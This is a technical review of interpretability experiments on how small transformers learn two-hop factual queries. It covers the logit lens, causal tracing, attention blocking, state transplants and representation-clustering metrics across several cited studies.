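This experiment measured the model's final answers to atomic queries, which can differ from what the lens finds at layer 5. The final-layer state at "teacher" isn't used to answer two-hop queries, so without the ID atomic facts, training puts little pressure on layers 6 to 8 to keep producing a name at that position. Accuracy on the missing facts could therefore fall even if S[5, r1] still represented Ben in a form close to his output vector. The OOD facts also provide little training for this. The default split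 has 2,000 of them, each ending in a randomly chosen entity, so an entity is the object of one such fact on average, and about 37% of entities are the object of none. The model would never have been trained to name those entities at position r1.

Even so, the result shows that a model can answer two-hop queries without being able to name the bridge entity when asked. Ye and colleagues found further support in a model trained only on two-hop examples, with no atomic facts of either kind. It also generalized to II queries, though considerably later than a model also trained on the ID facts.

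A second experiment removed only some of the ID atomic facts. For example, training might omit the atomic fact (Ada, teacher, Ben) but keep the two-hop example (Ada, teacher, city) → Oslo, the atomic fact (Cal, friend, Ben), and two-hop examples that start from that fact. No training example then has Ben as its target after "Ada, teacher". The model still learned to answer Ben, and this ability appeared at the same time as generalization to II queries.

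The shared prefix cannot explain the result for these missing facts, because the model was never trained directly on their answers. The two-hop examples must have made the state for (Ada, teacher) similar enough to the state for (Cal, friend) that the model converts both into Ben. The same similarity would help the model answer unseen queries. The recovered facts are therefore better evidence than ordinary decoding, and they count against the idea that the model stores every two-hop answer separately. They fit both the staged circuit and a pair code in which pairs with the same bridge entity have come to share nearly the same state.

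The difference between the two experiments probably comes from how many atomic facts remained for each bridge entity. If only some of the roughly 19 ID facts that end in an entity are removed, the rest still train the model to output it, but removing all of them leaves only about one OOD fact. Ye and colleagues argued that the ID facts confine the state at r1 to a region from which the model can decode b, which gives two-hop training a smaller space to search. If they are right, the shared prefix complicates the measurement but also helps explain why atomic facts speed up generalization.

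### Readable as an output, usable as an input

The logit lens tests whether a state resembles the model's output for b, but such a state may not work as the input that the second lookup needs. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (Lin, Chen and Xu, 2025) tested this kind of substitution. Its default training data contain atomic facts but no two-hop examples. The experimenters took the hidden state at r1 from the input (h, r1), for which the model had learned to answer b, and put it in the place of b in the input (b, r2). The model failed completely to produce t on OOD queries. Lin and colleagues attributed this to the training data, which did not require the model to treat b as an output and b as an input as the same thing.

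Zhang and colleagues measured a related difference in a model with two-hop training, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The layer-4 state at r1 had a similarity of 0.35 with the vector for b in the matrix E. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a similarity within about 0.04 of zero, so 0.35 is substantial and helps explain why the lens can find b. But the layer-5 state at r1 had a similarity of only −0.003 with the state one layer after b enters as an input token. The upper layers therefore receive b in a form almost unrelated to the one the lower layers use, which is consistent with the staged circuit's need for a second copy of the facts.

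## Causal tracing: which hidden states the answer depends on

Even if Ben can be read from S[5, r1], the model may not use that information when it answers Oslo. Testing whether the answer depends on a hidden state requires changing that state and seeing what happens to the answer. Wang and colleagues did this with causal tracing, also known as activation patching, which replaces one hidden state with its value from a different input and lets the rest of the model run as usual.

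### The three runs

To show how the method works, the toy graph needs two more ID facts, (Ada, doctor, Fay) and (Fay, city, Lima). Testing S[5, r1] on the query (Ada, teacher, city) then takes three runs:

1. In the normal run, the model processes (Ada, teacher, city) and answers Oslo. The experimenter saves every hidden state.
2. In the perturbed run, the experimenter changes "teacher" to "doctor". The model answers Lima, and the experimenter saves the hidden states again.
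3. In the intervention, the model processes (Ada, teacher, city) once more, but after layer 5 the experimenter replaces S[5, r1] with the value saved from the perturbed run. Layers 6 to 8 then compute an answer.

If the top token is no longer Oslo, the answer depended on S[5, r1]. Over N examples,

causal strength = (number of examples in which the top token changes) / N.

The new answer doesn't have to be Lima, because any change counts.

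The experimenter always changes the token at the same position as the state under test. To test a state at Ada's position, for example, they replace Ada with another entity. The replacement must change the model's answer in the perturbed run. Otherwise, an unchanged answer after the intervention would not show whether the answer depends on that state.

As with the logit lens, Wang and colleagues used 300 two-hop training examples at φ = 9 and checkpoints throughout grokking. They tested 21 hidden states, covering layers 1 to 7 at all three positions. With 300 examples, the standard error of a causal strength is at most about 0.03, so sampling noise cannot explain a large change.

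### Replacing a token instead of adding noise

Another way to create the perturbed run is to add random noise to the vector for "teacher". Wang and colleagues avoided this because noise produces inputs unlike any the model saw in training. They relied on *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023), which compared the two methods on pretrained models.

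One task was to complete a sentence in which John and Mary go somewhere and John gives something to Mary. GPT-2 small has attention heads that copy the right name to the output. These heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on that name in normal prompts, but with noise they split their attention almost evenly between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Noise therefore disrupted the copying mechanism as well as removing information. On factual prompts in the larger GPT-2 XL, the peak effect was two to five times as high with noise as with token replacement, so the choice of method can change which layers seem to matter.

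Replacing a token keeps the input similar to the training data only if the new query is valid. Wang and colleagues described the replacement as a random token of the same type that changes the answer. If they drew relations from all 200, fewer than one in ten would have belonged to Ada, since each entity has only 20. Most perturbed runs would then have paired Ada with a relation she doesn't have, and S[5, r1] would have held no particular bridge entity. A changed answer would still show that the model uses the state, but the answer might have changed because the state was unusual.

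### What the design settles in advance

Some causal strengths follow from the design, regardless of what the model has learned. Changing "city" to "employer" leaves the states at Ada and "teacher" unchanged, because the causal mask keeps information at the last position from reaching them. Replacing S[i, r2] then makes all three states at layer i match the perturbed run, so the model must give that run's answer, Acme. Every state at the last position therefore has a causal strength of exactly 1.

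The same applies to layer 0 at the other two positions, where replacing the vector for "teacher" is the same as typing "doctor" in its place. By layer 8, the states at Ada and "teacher" can no longer affect the answer, so their strength is 0.

| Position | Layer 0 | Layers 1 to 7 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h (Ada) | 1 by design | Depends on the model | 0 by design |
| r1 ("teacher") | 1 by design | Depends on the model | 0 by design |
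| r2 ("city") | 1 by design | 1 by design | 1 by design |

The causal strength at "teacher" must therefore drop from 1 to 0 between the input and the last layer, and the experiment measures where this drop happens. The strength stays high as long as the "city" position still has to read something from "teacher", so S[5, r1] should have a high causal strength in the staged circuit and a low one in a model that combines all three tokens earlier.

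### How the dependence changes during grokking

At the start of grokking, when training accuracy had just levelled off, the link from S[5, r1] to the answer was very weak. Replacing the state for (Ada, teacher) with the one for (Ada, doctor) after layer 5 would usually not have changed the answer from Oslo. The link then grew much stronger. Wang and colleagues showed the strengths as coloured grids without numerical values, but they described the changes as smooth and always in one direction.

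They also tested what affects S[5, r2]. After grokking, changing Ada or "teacher" did not change this state's top token under the logit lens, which remained "city". The state could still carry traces of Ada or "teacher" that were too small to displace "city".

These two results describe the same shift in timing, in which information about "teacher" comes to reach the position of "city" only after layer 5. If the lower layers put nothing about "teacher" into S[5, r2], then replacing S[5, r1] makes all three layer-5 states match the perturbed run, so the answer has to change. The logit-lens finding that "city" becomes easier to read from S[5, r2] during grokking probably reflects this shift too. The three measurements support one another, but they should not count as independent evidence.

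The shift is more informative because Wang and colleagues traced training examples. The model answered these correctly from the start of grokking to the end, so a change in accuracy cannot explain the change in causal strength. If the early model had memorized (Ada, teacher, city) → Oslo, it later produced the same answer by a route through S[5, r1]. The new route therefore took over answers the model already had, as well as handling unseen queries. Some of the memorized association may survive in the weights, but it is too weak to keep Oslo as the top prediction when S[5, r1] points to a different answer.

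Using training examples also has a drawback, because the traced queries are not the ones that show generalization. The argument therefore relies on the model answering unseen II queries by the same route. It probably does, because the state for (Ada, teacher) is the same whatever relation comes next.

Causal tracing produces a staged graph for only some tasks. Wang and colleagues also trained a model to compare two entities, for example to say which of two people is younger. The input names an attribute and then the two entities. The lower layers retrieved both ages in parallel, each at its own position, and the upper layers compared them. The state at the first position still mattered at layer 7, whereas in two-hop queries it is unimportant by layer 5.

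### From nine states to six

The six states of the staged circuit are the ones that Wang and colleagues kept from nine at layers 0, 5 and 8. The causal mask allows twelve links between the nine states, six from layer 0 to layer 5 and six from layer 5 to layer 8. They removed states and links for the following reasons:

| State | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| S[0, h], S[0, r1], S[0, r2] | Keep | They are the input. |
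| S[5, h] | Remove | Its causal strength is low after grokking. |
| S[5, r1] | Keep | Its causal strength is high after grokking. |
| S[5, r2] | Keep | It is the only layer-5 state that can contain r2. |
| S[8, h], S[8, r1] | Remove | No path leads from them to the answer. |
| S[8, r2] | Keep | It gives the answer. |

Removing three states also removes the five links connected to them. Wang and colleagues removed two more links, from S[0, h] and S[0, r1] to S[5, r2], because changing Ada or "teacher" didn't affect S[5, r2]. Of the five remaining links, two carry Ada and "teacher" to S[5, r1], one carries "city" to S[5, r2], and two carry the layer-5 states to the answer.

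Only three of these removals, those of the state S[5, h] and the two links into S[5, r2], are based on experimental results. The rest follow from the transformer's structure.

The experimental removals also show, by elimination, that information about Ada reaches the answer mainly through S[5, r1]. After layer 5, the information could be at any of the three positions, but the upper layers make little use of S[5, h], and changing Ada doesn't change the top token at S[5, r2]. A more direct test would change Ada instead of "teacher" and then replace S[5, r1], but Wang and colleagues did not report one. Zhang and Nanda found that the choice of which token to change can matter a great deal. In the task with John and Mary, changing the second mention of John revealed at most one of the three main name-copying heads, whereas changing the two names earlier in the sentence revealed all three with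 almost every method.

### Blocking attention instead of replacing states

Zhang and colleagues tested the same link in their own eight-layer model by blocking attention from r2's position to r1's position in three consecutive layers. They moved this three-layer window through the model and measured accuracy each time. For comparison, they did the same with atomic facts such as (Ben, city, Oslo), blocking attention from "city" to "Ben".

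| Input | Blocked attention | Effect in the lower layers | Effect in layers 6 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Ada, teacher, city) | From "city" to "teacher" | Almost none | Accuracy drops to nearly zero |
| (Ben, city) | From "city" to Ben | Accuracy drops significantly | Minor |

In a two-hop query, "city" is the only token after "teacher". S[5, r1] can therefore affect the answer only if the position of "city" attends to it in layers 6 to 8. Blocking that attention cuts the link that Wang and colleagues traced, without inserting a state from another query.

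Blocking attention also puts the model in an unfamiliar condition, but general damage is unlikely to explain the collapse on two-hop queries when the upper layers were blocked. A block of the same size in the lower layers did little harm, and the model could still recall atomic facts with attention blocked in layers 6 to 8.

The lower-layer result is limited evidence because blocking layers 1 to 3 leaves layers 4 and 5 open, and information about "teacher" could still cross there. Blocking layers 6 to 8 left all five lower layers open, but accuracy fell to nearly zero, so whatever information crosses in those lower layers is not enough to produce the answer.

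The window also can't show whether the second lookup needs one upper layer or several. Zhang and Nanda found that patching several layers together can exaggerate how concentrated an effect is. When they restored groups of neighbouring feed-forward layers in GPT-2 XL, the peak effect was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the effects from restoring each layer alone. They recommended testing single layers first. In the eight-layer model, layer 7 might do most of this lookup, or either of two layers might be able to do it when the other is blocked.

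Zhang and colleagues also added Gaussian noise to the layer-5 state at r1, and accuracy on two-hop queries dropped. This agrees with the other results but is weaker evidence, because a noisy state may disrupt the upper layers even when they don't need its original content.

### What a weak link can hide

The early model may have used S[5, r1] even though the link is weak at the start of grokking. Causal strength counts an example only when another token overtakes Oslo, so it misses smaller effects. Suppose Oslo leads Lima by 9 points in the normal run and trails it by 9 in the perturbed run. If replacing S[5, r1] cuts Oslo's lead to 2, the state has moved the scores 7/18, or about 39%, of the way from the normal run to the perturbed run. Oslo still comes first, so this example adds nothing to the causal strength.

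Zhang and Nanda recommended measuring the difference between the two answers' scores, which would register the 39%. They did not test Wang and colleagues' measure, which records only whether the top token changes. A graded measure would show whether the new route was already growing while memorized answers still determined the model's output. The early model's accuracy on unseen II queries was low but well above chance, which gives some reason to expect that the route was already growing.

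Redundancy can also hide a contribution. If the memorized association and the new route both lead to Oslo, the model still answers Oslo when the new route is disrupted. The reverse experiment puts a state from the normal run into the perturbed run and tests whether the original answer returns. Zhang and Nanda patched in this direction and left a comparison of the two directions to future work. The two directions could give different results for an early checkpoint, because a state may help restore an answer that the model can also produce without it.

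The same limits apply to the rising curve. At each checkpoint, the causal strength is the share of examples that have crossed a threshold. A smooth rise could mean that examples switch to the new route one at a time, or that the new route strengthens for all of them together and they cross the threshold at different times.

### What a strong link leaves open

A high causal strength shows that the answer depends on S[5, r1], but it doesn't show which part of the state matters, because the intervention replaces all 768 numbers at once. In Zhang and colleagues' model, the layer-4 state at r1 has a cosine similarity of 0.35 with Ben's output vector, so only 0.35², or about 12%, of the state's squared length lies along that vector. The intervention also changes the other 88%, and the upper layers might use some of that instead.

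Ben could be readable at S[5, r1], and the answer could depend on that state, even if the state encoded the pair (Ada, teacher) rather than Ben.

Causal tracing is evidence against one version of the memorizing solution, in which the lower layers combine all three tokens and the answer no longer needs S[5, r1]. That version fits the start of grokking but not the end. Because all the traced examples came from the training set, only the model's accuracy on unseen II queries is evidence against two-stage memorization with unrelated pair codes.

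### Layers and positions, but no heads or neurons

Each node in the graph is a whole hidden state, which is a sum of many contributions. S[5, r1] has 1 + 5 × 13 = 66 of them, the input vector plus the outputs of 12 attention heads and a feed-forward part in each of five layers. The graph doesn't show which of these 66 find Ben, or which of the 36 heads in layers 6 to 8 bring the result to the position of "city". It also doesn't locate the weights that store (Ben, city, Oslo), so the second copy of the facts in the upper layers remains an inference from the graph.

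*An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization* (2025) shows what a finer description would involve, though for a different task and an encoder-decoder transformer. It measures how much each decoder head contributes to the output scores and identifies a single head that passes token identities to the output layer. It then works backwards to two encoder heads that help determine where this head attends.

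*How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (2025) describes a three-layer transformer at the level of attention heads, but the facts are given in the model's prompt. Skipping all the feed-forward layers barely changed its performance. This may not hold for grokked models, which must store their facts in their weights. Earlier research on GPT-2 XL, which Zhang and Nanda re-examined, had linked factual recall to the feed-forward layers.

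A limited search of work from 2025 onward found no study that identifies the individual heads or neurons that make up the grokked two-hop circuit. In October 2026, Venuto and Venuto still described the circuit only in terms of lower and upper layers.

The boundary at layer 5 is also specific to the eight-layer model. Zhang and colleagues reported that it shifted only during early memorization, but their model was no deeper. Wang and colleagues reported accuracy, but no causal tracing, for their 24-layer and 36-layer models. The staged circuit requires the first lookup to finish early enough for the second to follow. In a deeper model, the boundary might fall at a different layer, or the two lookups might overlap if different facts take different numbers of layers to retrieve.

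## Transplanted states: whether the bridge entity is reused across queries

In causal tracing, any change in the model's answer counts as evidence that S[5, r1] matters. To test more specifically whether that state represents Ben, an experimenter can move it into a query about someone else's city. If it does represent Ben, the model should answer with Ben's city.

### Moving Ben into another query

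Ye and colleagues tested this prediction with a method they call cross-query semantic patching. To apply it to the toy graph, suppose for now that all six facts are ID. The source query is (Ada, teacher, employer) and the target query is (Dan, boss, city).

1. The model processes the source query, and the experimenter saves S[5, r1], the state at "teacher".
2. The model processes the target query, whose correct answer is Rome because Dan's boss is Eve.
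3. After layer 5, the experimenter replaces the state at "boss" with the saved state.
4. Layers 6 to 8 finish the computation. The transplant succeeds only if the top token is Oslo, Ben's city.

Oslo is the wrong answer to both queries. If the saved state carried the source query's answer, the model would output Acme, and if the transplant only disrupted the target query, its output would be arbitrary.

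The source's second relation can't affect the transplanted state because of the causal mask. The target's second relation matters because the test has an expected answer only if Ben has a city. About one random target in ten would meet this condition.

### Where and when the transplant works

Ye and colleagues repeated the transplant across layers and positions and measured how often the model gave the expected answer. The transplants succeeded mostly at r1 in the middle layers, and they used S[5, r1] as the reference state for their later measurements.

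The design mostly determines the position. The state at Ada's position cannot contain Ben, because the model computes it without access to "teacher". The state at the last position might contain him, but replacing it also removes "city" from the target query, so only r1 is left. Even at r1, the design determines the outcome at layers 0 and 8, as it does in causal tracing.

The transplant is informative because it works at some layers in between. At those layers, the model must have finished looking up Ada's teacher but not yet used the result at the position of "city", as the staged circuit predicts. Causal tracing had already located a state around layer 5 that the answer depends on, and the transplant shows that this state leads to the answer for Ben.

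During memorization, the success rate was close to zero at every layer and position, even though most bridge entities could already be decoded from S[5, r1] with the logit lens. The state at "teacher" could therefore favour Ben as an output token without making the rest of the model answer a question about him.

After memorization, Ye and colleagues tested transplants in three settings. They used bridge entities from ID facts while the model was learning II queries, then from ID facts and, separately, OOD facts while it was learning OI queries. The successful transplants were in the same place in all three settings. They chose settings in which the model could already handle that kind of first hop, so they did not test whether transplants of OOD bridge entities fail before the model learns OI queries.

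### Replacing Ben with Ben

Zhang and colleagues tested the opposite prediction, that swapping one representation of Ben for another should leave the answer unchanged. In a two-hop training example such as (Ada, teacher, city) → Oslo, they replaced S[5, r1] with the layer-5 state at "friend" from the atomic fact (Cal, friend, Ben) and checked whether the model still answered Oslo. They repeated this throughout training, with replacement states from both ID and OOD facts.

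An unchanged answer could mean that the model ignores S[5, r1]. The Gaussian-noise experiment described earlier controls for this, since destroying the state lowered accuracy.

Alternatively, the position of "city" may already contain Oslo by layer 5, as it might in a memorizing model. To rule this out, Zhang and colleagues also replaced the state at "city" with one from another two-hop query whose answer was not Oslo. For Oslo to remain the right answer, the other query must share the second relation, as (Dan, boss, city) → Rome does. The model could then reach Oslo only by using the new state at r1.

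With this control, the states after layer 5 come from three inputs. Ada's state comes from the original query, the state for Ben comes from (Cal, friend), and the state for "city" comes from (Dan, boss, city). Moving the state for (Cal, friend) directly into (Dan, boss, city) would give almost the same combination, with Dan's state in place of Ada's. The head entity's state matters little after grokking, so the two papers' results are best read as coming from independent runs of nearly the same experiment.

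The control makes success more convincing, but it also makes early failure harder to interpret, because in a memorizing model the replacement state for "city" may already make Rome more likely. The state for Ben would then have to outweigh that effect before Oslo could become the top token.

Early in training, replacement success was low for both ID and OOD facts. Success with ID facts rose first, along with accuracy on unseen II queries. Success with OOD facts rose later, along with accuracy on OI queries, which eventually passed 80%. This comparison, which was missing from the experiment by Ye and colleagues, shows that while the model is still learning II queries, its upper layers can use the state for Ben when it comes from an ID fact but often not when it comes from an OOD fact.

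### Could a memorized pair explain the result?

A pair code could also pass the transplant test. If (Ada, teacher, city) was a training example, the upper layers might have memorized Oslo as the answer for that code combined with "city". Moving the code into Dan's query would then produce Oslo. The replacement test has the same weakness if training included (Cal, friend, city).

Neither paper reports excluding such cases. Both training sets cover about 38% of all II queries, so about that share of randomly chosen ID transplants would recreate a combination from training. A model with an unrelated code for every pair could succeed on those transplants but would almost always fail on the rest. Neither paper reports success separately for trained and untrained combinations, which would show whether the model follows this pattern.

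Bridge entities from OOD facts avoid this problem. If (Cal, friend, Ben) is an OOD fact, no two-hop training example begins with "Cal, friend", so the upper layers cannot have memorized an answer for that pair with "city" or any other relation. Yet both papers found that transplants from OOD facts began to work late in training. So the upper layers were using states they had never been trained to combine with a second relation.

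The most likely explanation is that the state for (Cal, friend) had come to resemble the states for ID pairs that lead to Ben. The pair-code account is consistent with this only if all the pairs that lead to Ben have nearly the same code, and in that case the account hardly differs from the staged circuit.

However, most of the evidence against memorized pairs comes from accuracy on OI queries, and the transplants add less evidence than they seem to. After grokking, S[5, h] has little influence and S[5, r2] contains little besides the second relation. Moving the state for (Cal, friend) into (Dan, boss, city) therefore gives the upper layers almost the same input as the ordinary query (Cal, friend, city). A model that answers this query correctly should usually pass the transplant test too.

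This overlap helps explain why replacement success and accuracy rise together. Zhang and colleagues concluded that increasingly consistent representations of the same entity drive generalization. Their curves fit that conclusion but cannot establish it, because both partly measure the same ability.

The transplants on their own show that one state carries everything the second lookup needs from the first hop. A memorizing model lacks this property. During memorization, the model could answer every training example, and by the estimate above, about 38% of random ID transplants would have recreated a training example. Almost none of the transplants succeeded, so moving S[5, r1] did not transfer the knowledge behind those answers.

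Like causal tracing, both experiments replaced the whole state, so they don't identify which part of it represents Ben. In *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?* (2026), Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues replaced only the part that linear classifiers associated with the entity. They studied looped transformers, which run the same layers several times, on chains of facts stored in the weights. Inserting a different entity redirected the later steps and changed the final answer. Inserting the same entity from a query that reached it through different relations preserved the original answer in over 99.5% of cases, provided the remaining relations matched. The comparison with ordinary transformers is limited because a looped model doesn't need a second copy of its facts.

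### Measuring how similar the states are

If the states for different pairs have merged, their vectors should point in similar directions. Ye and colleagues measured this at S[5, r1] with two scores. For a bridge entity b, let x₁, …, xₙ be the states reached through ID facts, let c be their average, and let y₁, …, yₘ be the states reached through OOD facts. Then

ID cohesion = (1/n) × [cos(x₁, c) + … + cos(xₙ, c)]

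OOD alignment = (1/m) × [cos(y₁, c) + … + cos(yₘ, c)],

where cos is cosine similarity. For Ben, cohesion is high if the states for (Ada, teacher) and other ID pairs that lead to him all point the same way. Alignment is high if the states from OOD facts about him point that way too. Ye and colleagues calculated the scores for each entity and then averaged them.

Cohesion and alignment have different baselines. Each ID state is included in the average it is compared with, so even unrelated ID states would have a cohesion above zero. For 19 mutually orthogonal vectors of equal length, cohesion would be 1/√19, or about 0.23. OOD states are not included in the average, so unrelated ones would have an alignment near zero.

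Cohesion rose steadily along with accuracy on unseen II queries. Alignment began to rise later, along with accuracy on OI queries. Ye and colleagues also plotted the states for one randomly chosen entity in two dimensions. These states were scattered during memorization. The states from ID facts then formed a tight cluster, and the states from OOD facts moved towards it as the model learned OI queries.

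Neither score compares the states of different entities. If all the states at r1 shared a large common component, both scores could be high even though Ben and Eve were hard to tell apart. Chang and colleagues used a measure that accounts for this:

gap = average cosine similarity between states with the same bridge − average cosine similarity between states with different bridges.

They calculated this gap for a model trained on 10,000 two-hop examples built from 50 tokens. The gap was larger for test queries whose pairs had shared more contexts with other pairs that led to the same bridge. Causal tracing indicated that the clusters contributed to the model's answers. Queries showed no clustering if substituting equivalent pairs could not connect them to a training example.

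### Why the OOD states join the cluster

Chang and colleagues' models saw no atomic facts, but Ye and colleagues' training data included them. Training on these facts teaches the model to output Ben after both "Ada, teacher" and "Cal, friend", even if the second pair never appears in a two-hop example. Ye and colleagues proposed that this shared target gives OOD pairs another way to join the cluster, by pulling their states towards those of ID pairs, which the upper layers have already learned to use.

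This was tested by training a model on OOD atomic facts and two-hop examples but no ID atomic facts. Accuracy on OI queries stayed near chance. Without ID atomic facts, no training had pushed the ID states into a form that also produces the bridge entity's name, so learning the OOD facts did not bring the ID and OOD states closer together.

Another experiment kept the total number of atomic facts fixed and varied the share that were ID (80%, 50% or 30%). All three models learned to answer unseen II queries, but only the one with 80% ID facts also learned to answer OI queries. Its alignment rose, while alignment in the other two stayed low.

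The ID share may not have been the only difference that mattered. Ye and colleagues held the ratio of two-hop examples to ID facts constant, so the share of II queries seen in training rose as the ID share fell. When only 30% of facts are ID, each has about 6 ID continuations, and their usual ratio of 7.2 would require more two-hop examples than the graph contains. Either the constant ratio was below 7.2 or the three runs did not all use the same ratio.

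Ye and colleagues called success on OI queries illusory because it depends on the position that atomic and two-hop inputs share. This is a fair point about how the model learns to answer these queries, but the resulting computation is still staged. Once the states have merged, the upper layers use Ben in the same way whether he came from an ID or an OOD fact.

The evidence from cohesion and alignment is correlational. A more direct test would be to change a state's alignment and measure whether accuracy changes too. *DiscoLoop* (2026) describes such an intervention in a looped transformer, where making the bridge state more like an input vector improved two-hop accuracy without further training.

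### What else the states contain

Even tightly clustered states might carry information besides the bridge entity's identity. Zhang and colleagues averaged the layer-5 states for each entity over its ID facts and compared the averages. Two entities had more similar states when they shared more of the heads and relations that led to them, or more of the answers that followed from them. Sharing outgoing relations made almost no difference.

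They interpreted this as a sign that the states reflect the structure of the graph. It could also mean that the states retain some information about their source. If Ben and Fay can both be reached from Ada, averaging would leave some information about Ada in both their states. Most pairs of entities share few neighbours, so the results for high overlap come from a small number of cases. Still, these results are a reason not to assume that the cluster for Ben represents only Ben.

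Transplants can still succeed despite such traces if the upper layers ignore them. The traces also limit what cosine similarity can establish, because the upper layers might read only a small part of the state. Two states could then work equally well despite a low similarity, or differ in the part that determines the answer despite a high one.

### Clusters without correct answers

Ye and colleagues argued that clustering is necessary for generalization but not sufficient. A two-hop answer requires a consistent representation of the bridge entity and a way to use it. In the eight-layer model, both developed at about the same time, so cohesion and accuracy rose together, and the two developments could not be distinguished from the curves.

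Ye and colleagues also trained a larger language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has about 1.5 billion parameters, on the same synthetic data. It went through the same phases, but cohesion and accuracy on II queries were more clearly separated than in the smaller model, with the states clustering early and accuracy improving later. They concluded that the model still had to learn how to get from a clustered state and a second relation to the answer.

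This result is good evidence that clustering is not sufficient for generalization. If states for Ben already form a cluster but the model cannot yet answer (Ada, teacher, employer), a later step must be missing. The evidence that clustering is necessary is weaker, since it consists mainly of runs in which clustering and generalization appeared together. The upper layers must treat states for the same entity alike, at least for the relation in question, but we cannot tell from the scores whether this requires a high cosine similarity across all 768 numbers.

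OI queries better isolate the effect of the representation, because their second hops are ID facts that the model has already learned to use. If the upper layers can already apply these facts, accuracy should depend mainly on whether the OOD states have joined the cluster. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy on OI queries fluctuated strongly during training, and alignment fluctuated with it. This is stronger evidence of a connection than if both had simply risen once, since many unrelated quantities can increase over a training run.

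### Two bridges in a three-hop query

A three-hop query has two bridge entities. If the toy graph also contained the fact (Acme, country, Norway), the query (Ada, teacher, employer, country) would lead through Ben and Acme to Norway. Because of the causal mask, "employer" is the earliest position where the model can compute the second bridge, Acme.

Ye and colleagues trained an eight-layer model on queries of this kind. The graph had 1,000 entities, 100 relations, 8,000 ID facts and 2,000 OOD facts. The 120,000 three-hop training examples covered about 23% of the possible chains made entirely of ID facts, and the model learned to answer unseen chains of this type.

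Ye and colleagues took S[5, r1] as the state for the first bridge and S[6, r2] as the state for the second. In the example, the state for Ben would be at "teacher" after layer 5, and the state for Acme would be at "employer" after layer 6. States with the same bridge entity became more similar at both locations, which supports the idea that the model does the lookups in sequence. However, they reported no transplants for three-hop queries, so the evidence that the model uses these states is less direct than in the two-hop case.

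The locations also leave few layers for the computation. If Ben only became available after layer 5, the model would have one layer to find his employer and two more to find Acme's country. Ben may instead be usable before layer 5, or Acme may not be fully resolved by layer 6. Transplants at each layer could show which of these is correct.

Ye and colleagues gave two different accounts of how cohesion developed in the three-hop run. In their main argument, they listed it with Qwen2.5-1.5B as a case where cohesion levelled off early and accuracy rose only gradually. In their detailed results, they wrote that cohesion for both bridges rose together with accuracy. The three-hop run is therefore weaker evidence than Qwen2.5-1.5B that clustering can come before the rise in accuracy.

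The results for OOD facts were more consistent. Among query types that contained an OOD fact, only the one with the OOD fact in the first hop and ID facts in both later hops improved significantly. Its accuracy closely followed how well the first bridge's OOD states aligned with the ID cluster.

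## What held-out facts and retraining show about the second hop

Moving Ben's hidden state into another query can change that query's answer to Oslo, but this doesn't show where the model stores the fact that Ben lives in Oslo. If layers 6 to 8 hold copies of only the facts used as second hops in training, the model should fail whenever a query needs any other fact as its second hop, no matter how reliably it recalls that fact in other contexts.

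### Accuracy on the four query types

Ye and colleagues tracked all four query types in an eight-layer model trained at φ = 7.2. Accuracy rose first on II queries and then, more slowly, on OI queries. It never rose on IO or OO queries. Zhang and colleagues saw the same order and the same two failures in their run of 3.5 million steps:

| Query type | First-hop fact used in two-hop training | Second-hop fact used in two-hop training | Accuracy late in training |
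|---|---|---|---|
| II | Yes | Yes | Perfect |
| OI | No | Yes | Above 80% |
| IO | Yes | No | Near chance |
| OO | No | No | Near chance |

The model's success depends on the second-hop fact. An out-of-distribution fact in the first hop only delays success until the state it produces for the bridge entity comes to resemble the states produced by in-distribution facts.

IO queries give the clearest evidence. Suppose Ada's teacher is Ben and (Ben, employer, Acme) is an OOD fact, so (Ada, teacher, employer) is an IO query. The model fails on this query but can answer (Ada, teacher, city). The causal mask makes the state at "teacher" the same in both queries, so the first lookup works and the failure must come from the second.

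Wang and colleagues concluded that the model does not generalize to OOD facts at all, but they tested only II and OO queries. OO queries fail in all three papers, so the results do not conflict. Wang and colleagues' explanation, that the upper layers store only facts seen as second hops, is compatible with success on OI queries and predicts failure on IO queries. The later experiments support this explanation, but they show that the conclusion holds only when the second hop is an OOD fact.

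Nobody knows whether Wang and colleagues' model would have answered OI queries. Models learn to answer these queries late in training, and Ye and colleagues trained for up to three weeks to reach that point. Wang and colleagues' longest runs took four days, on different hardware.

### Removing a fact from the second hop only

OOD facts also appear less often in training than ID facts, which could explain the IO failure. At φ = 7.2, an ID fact appears in the training set about 15 times, once alone and about seven times in each hop, while an OOD fact appears only once. The model might have learned OOD facts less well, or stored them in a form that is harder to use.

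Ye and colleagues ruled this out by holding facts out of one role at a time. They chose a set of ID facts and removed every two-hop training example that used one of them as the second hop. If (Ben, employer, Acme) in the toy graph were one of these facts, it would still appear alone in training. It could also still appear as the first hop of an example such as (Ben, employer, country) → Norway, if the graph also contained (Acme, country, Norway). But no training example would have a first hop that leads to Ben and a second hop that asks for his employer.

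The model consistently failed on test queries that needed one of these facts as the second hop. Its accuracy on other queries did not drop, even when they used the same facts as the first hop. So it could use (Ben, employer, Acme) to get from Ben to Norway, but not from Ada to Acme. Ye and colleagues got this result whether the training data included all the atomic facts or none of them.

Ordinary II queries could not have shown this, because in nearly all of them the second-hop fact had already been used as a second hop in training. Each ID fact has about seven such uses on average, so only about 28 of the 38,000 would have none by chance. These queries are new only in how they pair a first hop with a second.

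Because the graph is random, the model also can't infer Ben's employer from other facts. To answer (Ada, teacher, employer), it would have to use what it learned from the atomic fact or from the fact's use as a first hop. The failure shows that this knowledge does not carry over to the second hop, so the model does not use one store of facts for both lookups. The evidence that the second lookup happens in layers 6 to 8 comes instead from causal tracing and the attention-blocking experiment.

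A memorizing model would also fail this test. The evidence against memorization is that this model fails the test but answers ordinary II queries, which are equally new to the model.

### Facts used more often as second hops

If the upper layers learn second-hop facts one at a time, they should learn the frequent ones first. Ye and colleagues tested this at a single checkpoint early in generalization, when test accuracy was about 50%. They grouped facts by how many training examples used them as the second hop, then measured accuracy on test queries that used each group's facts in the same position. Accuracy rose with the number of training examples.

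The paper's text describes II queries, but the figure caption lists OI queries. Both types have ID facts as second hops, so the comparison makes sense either way.

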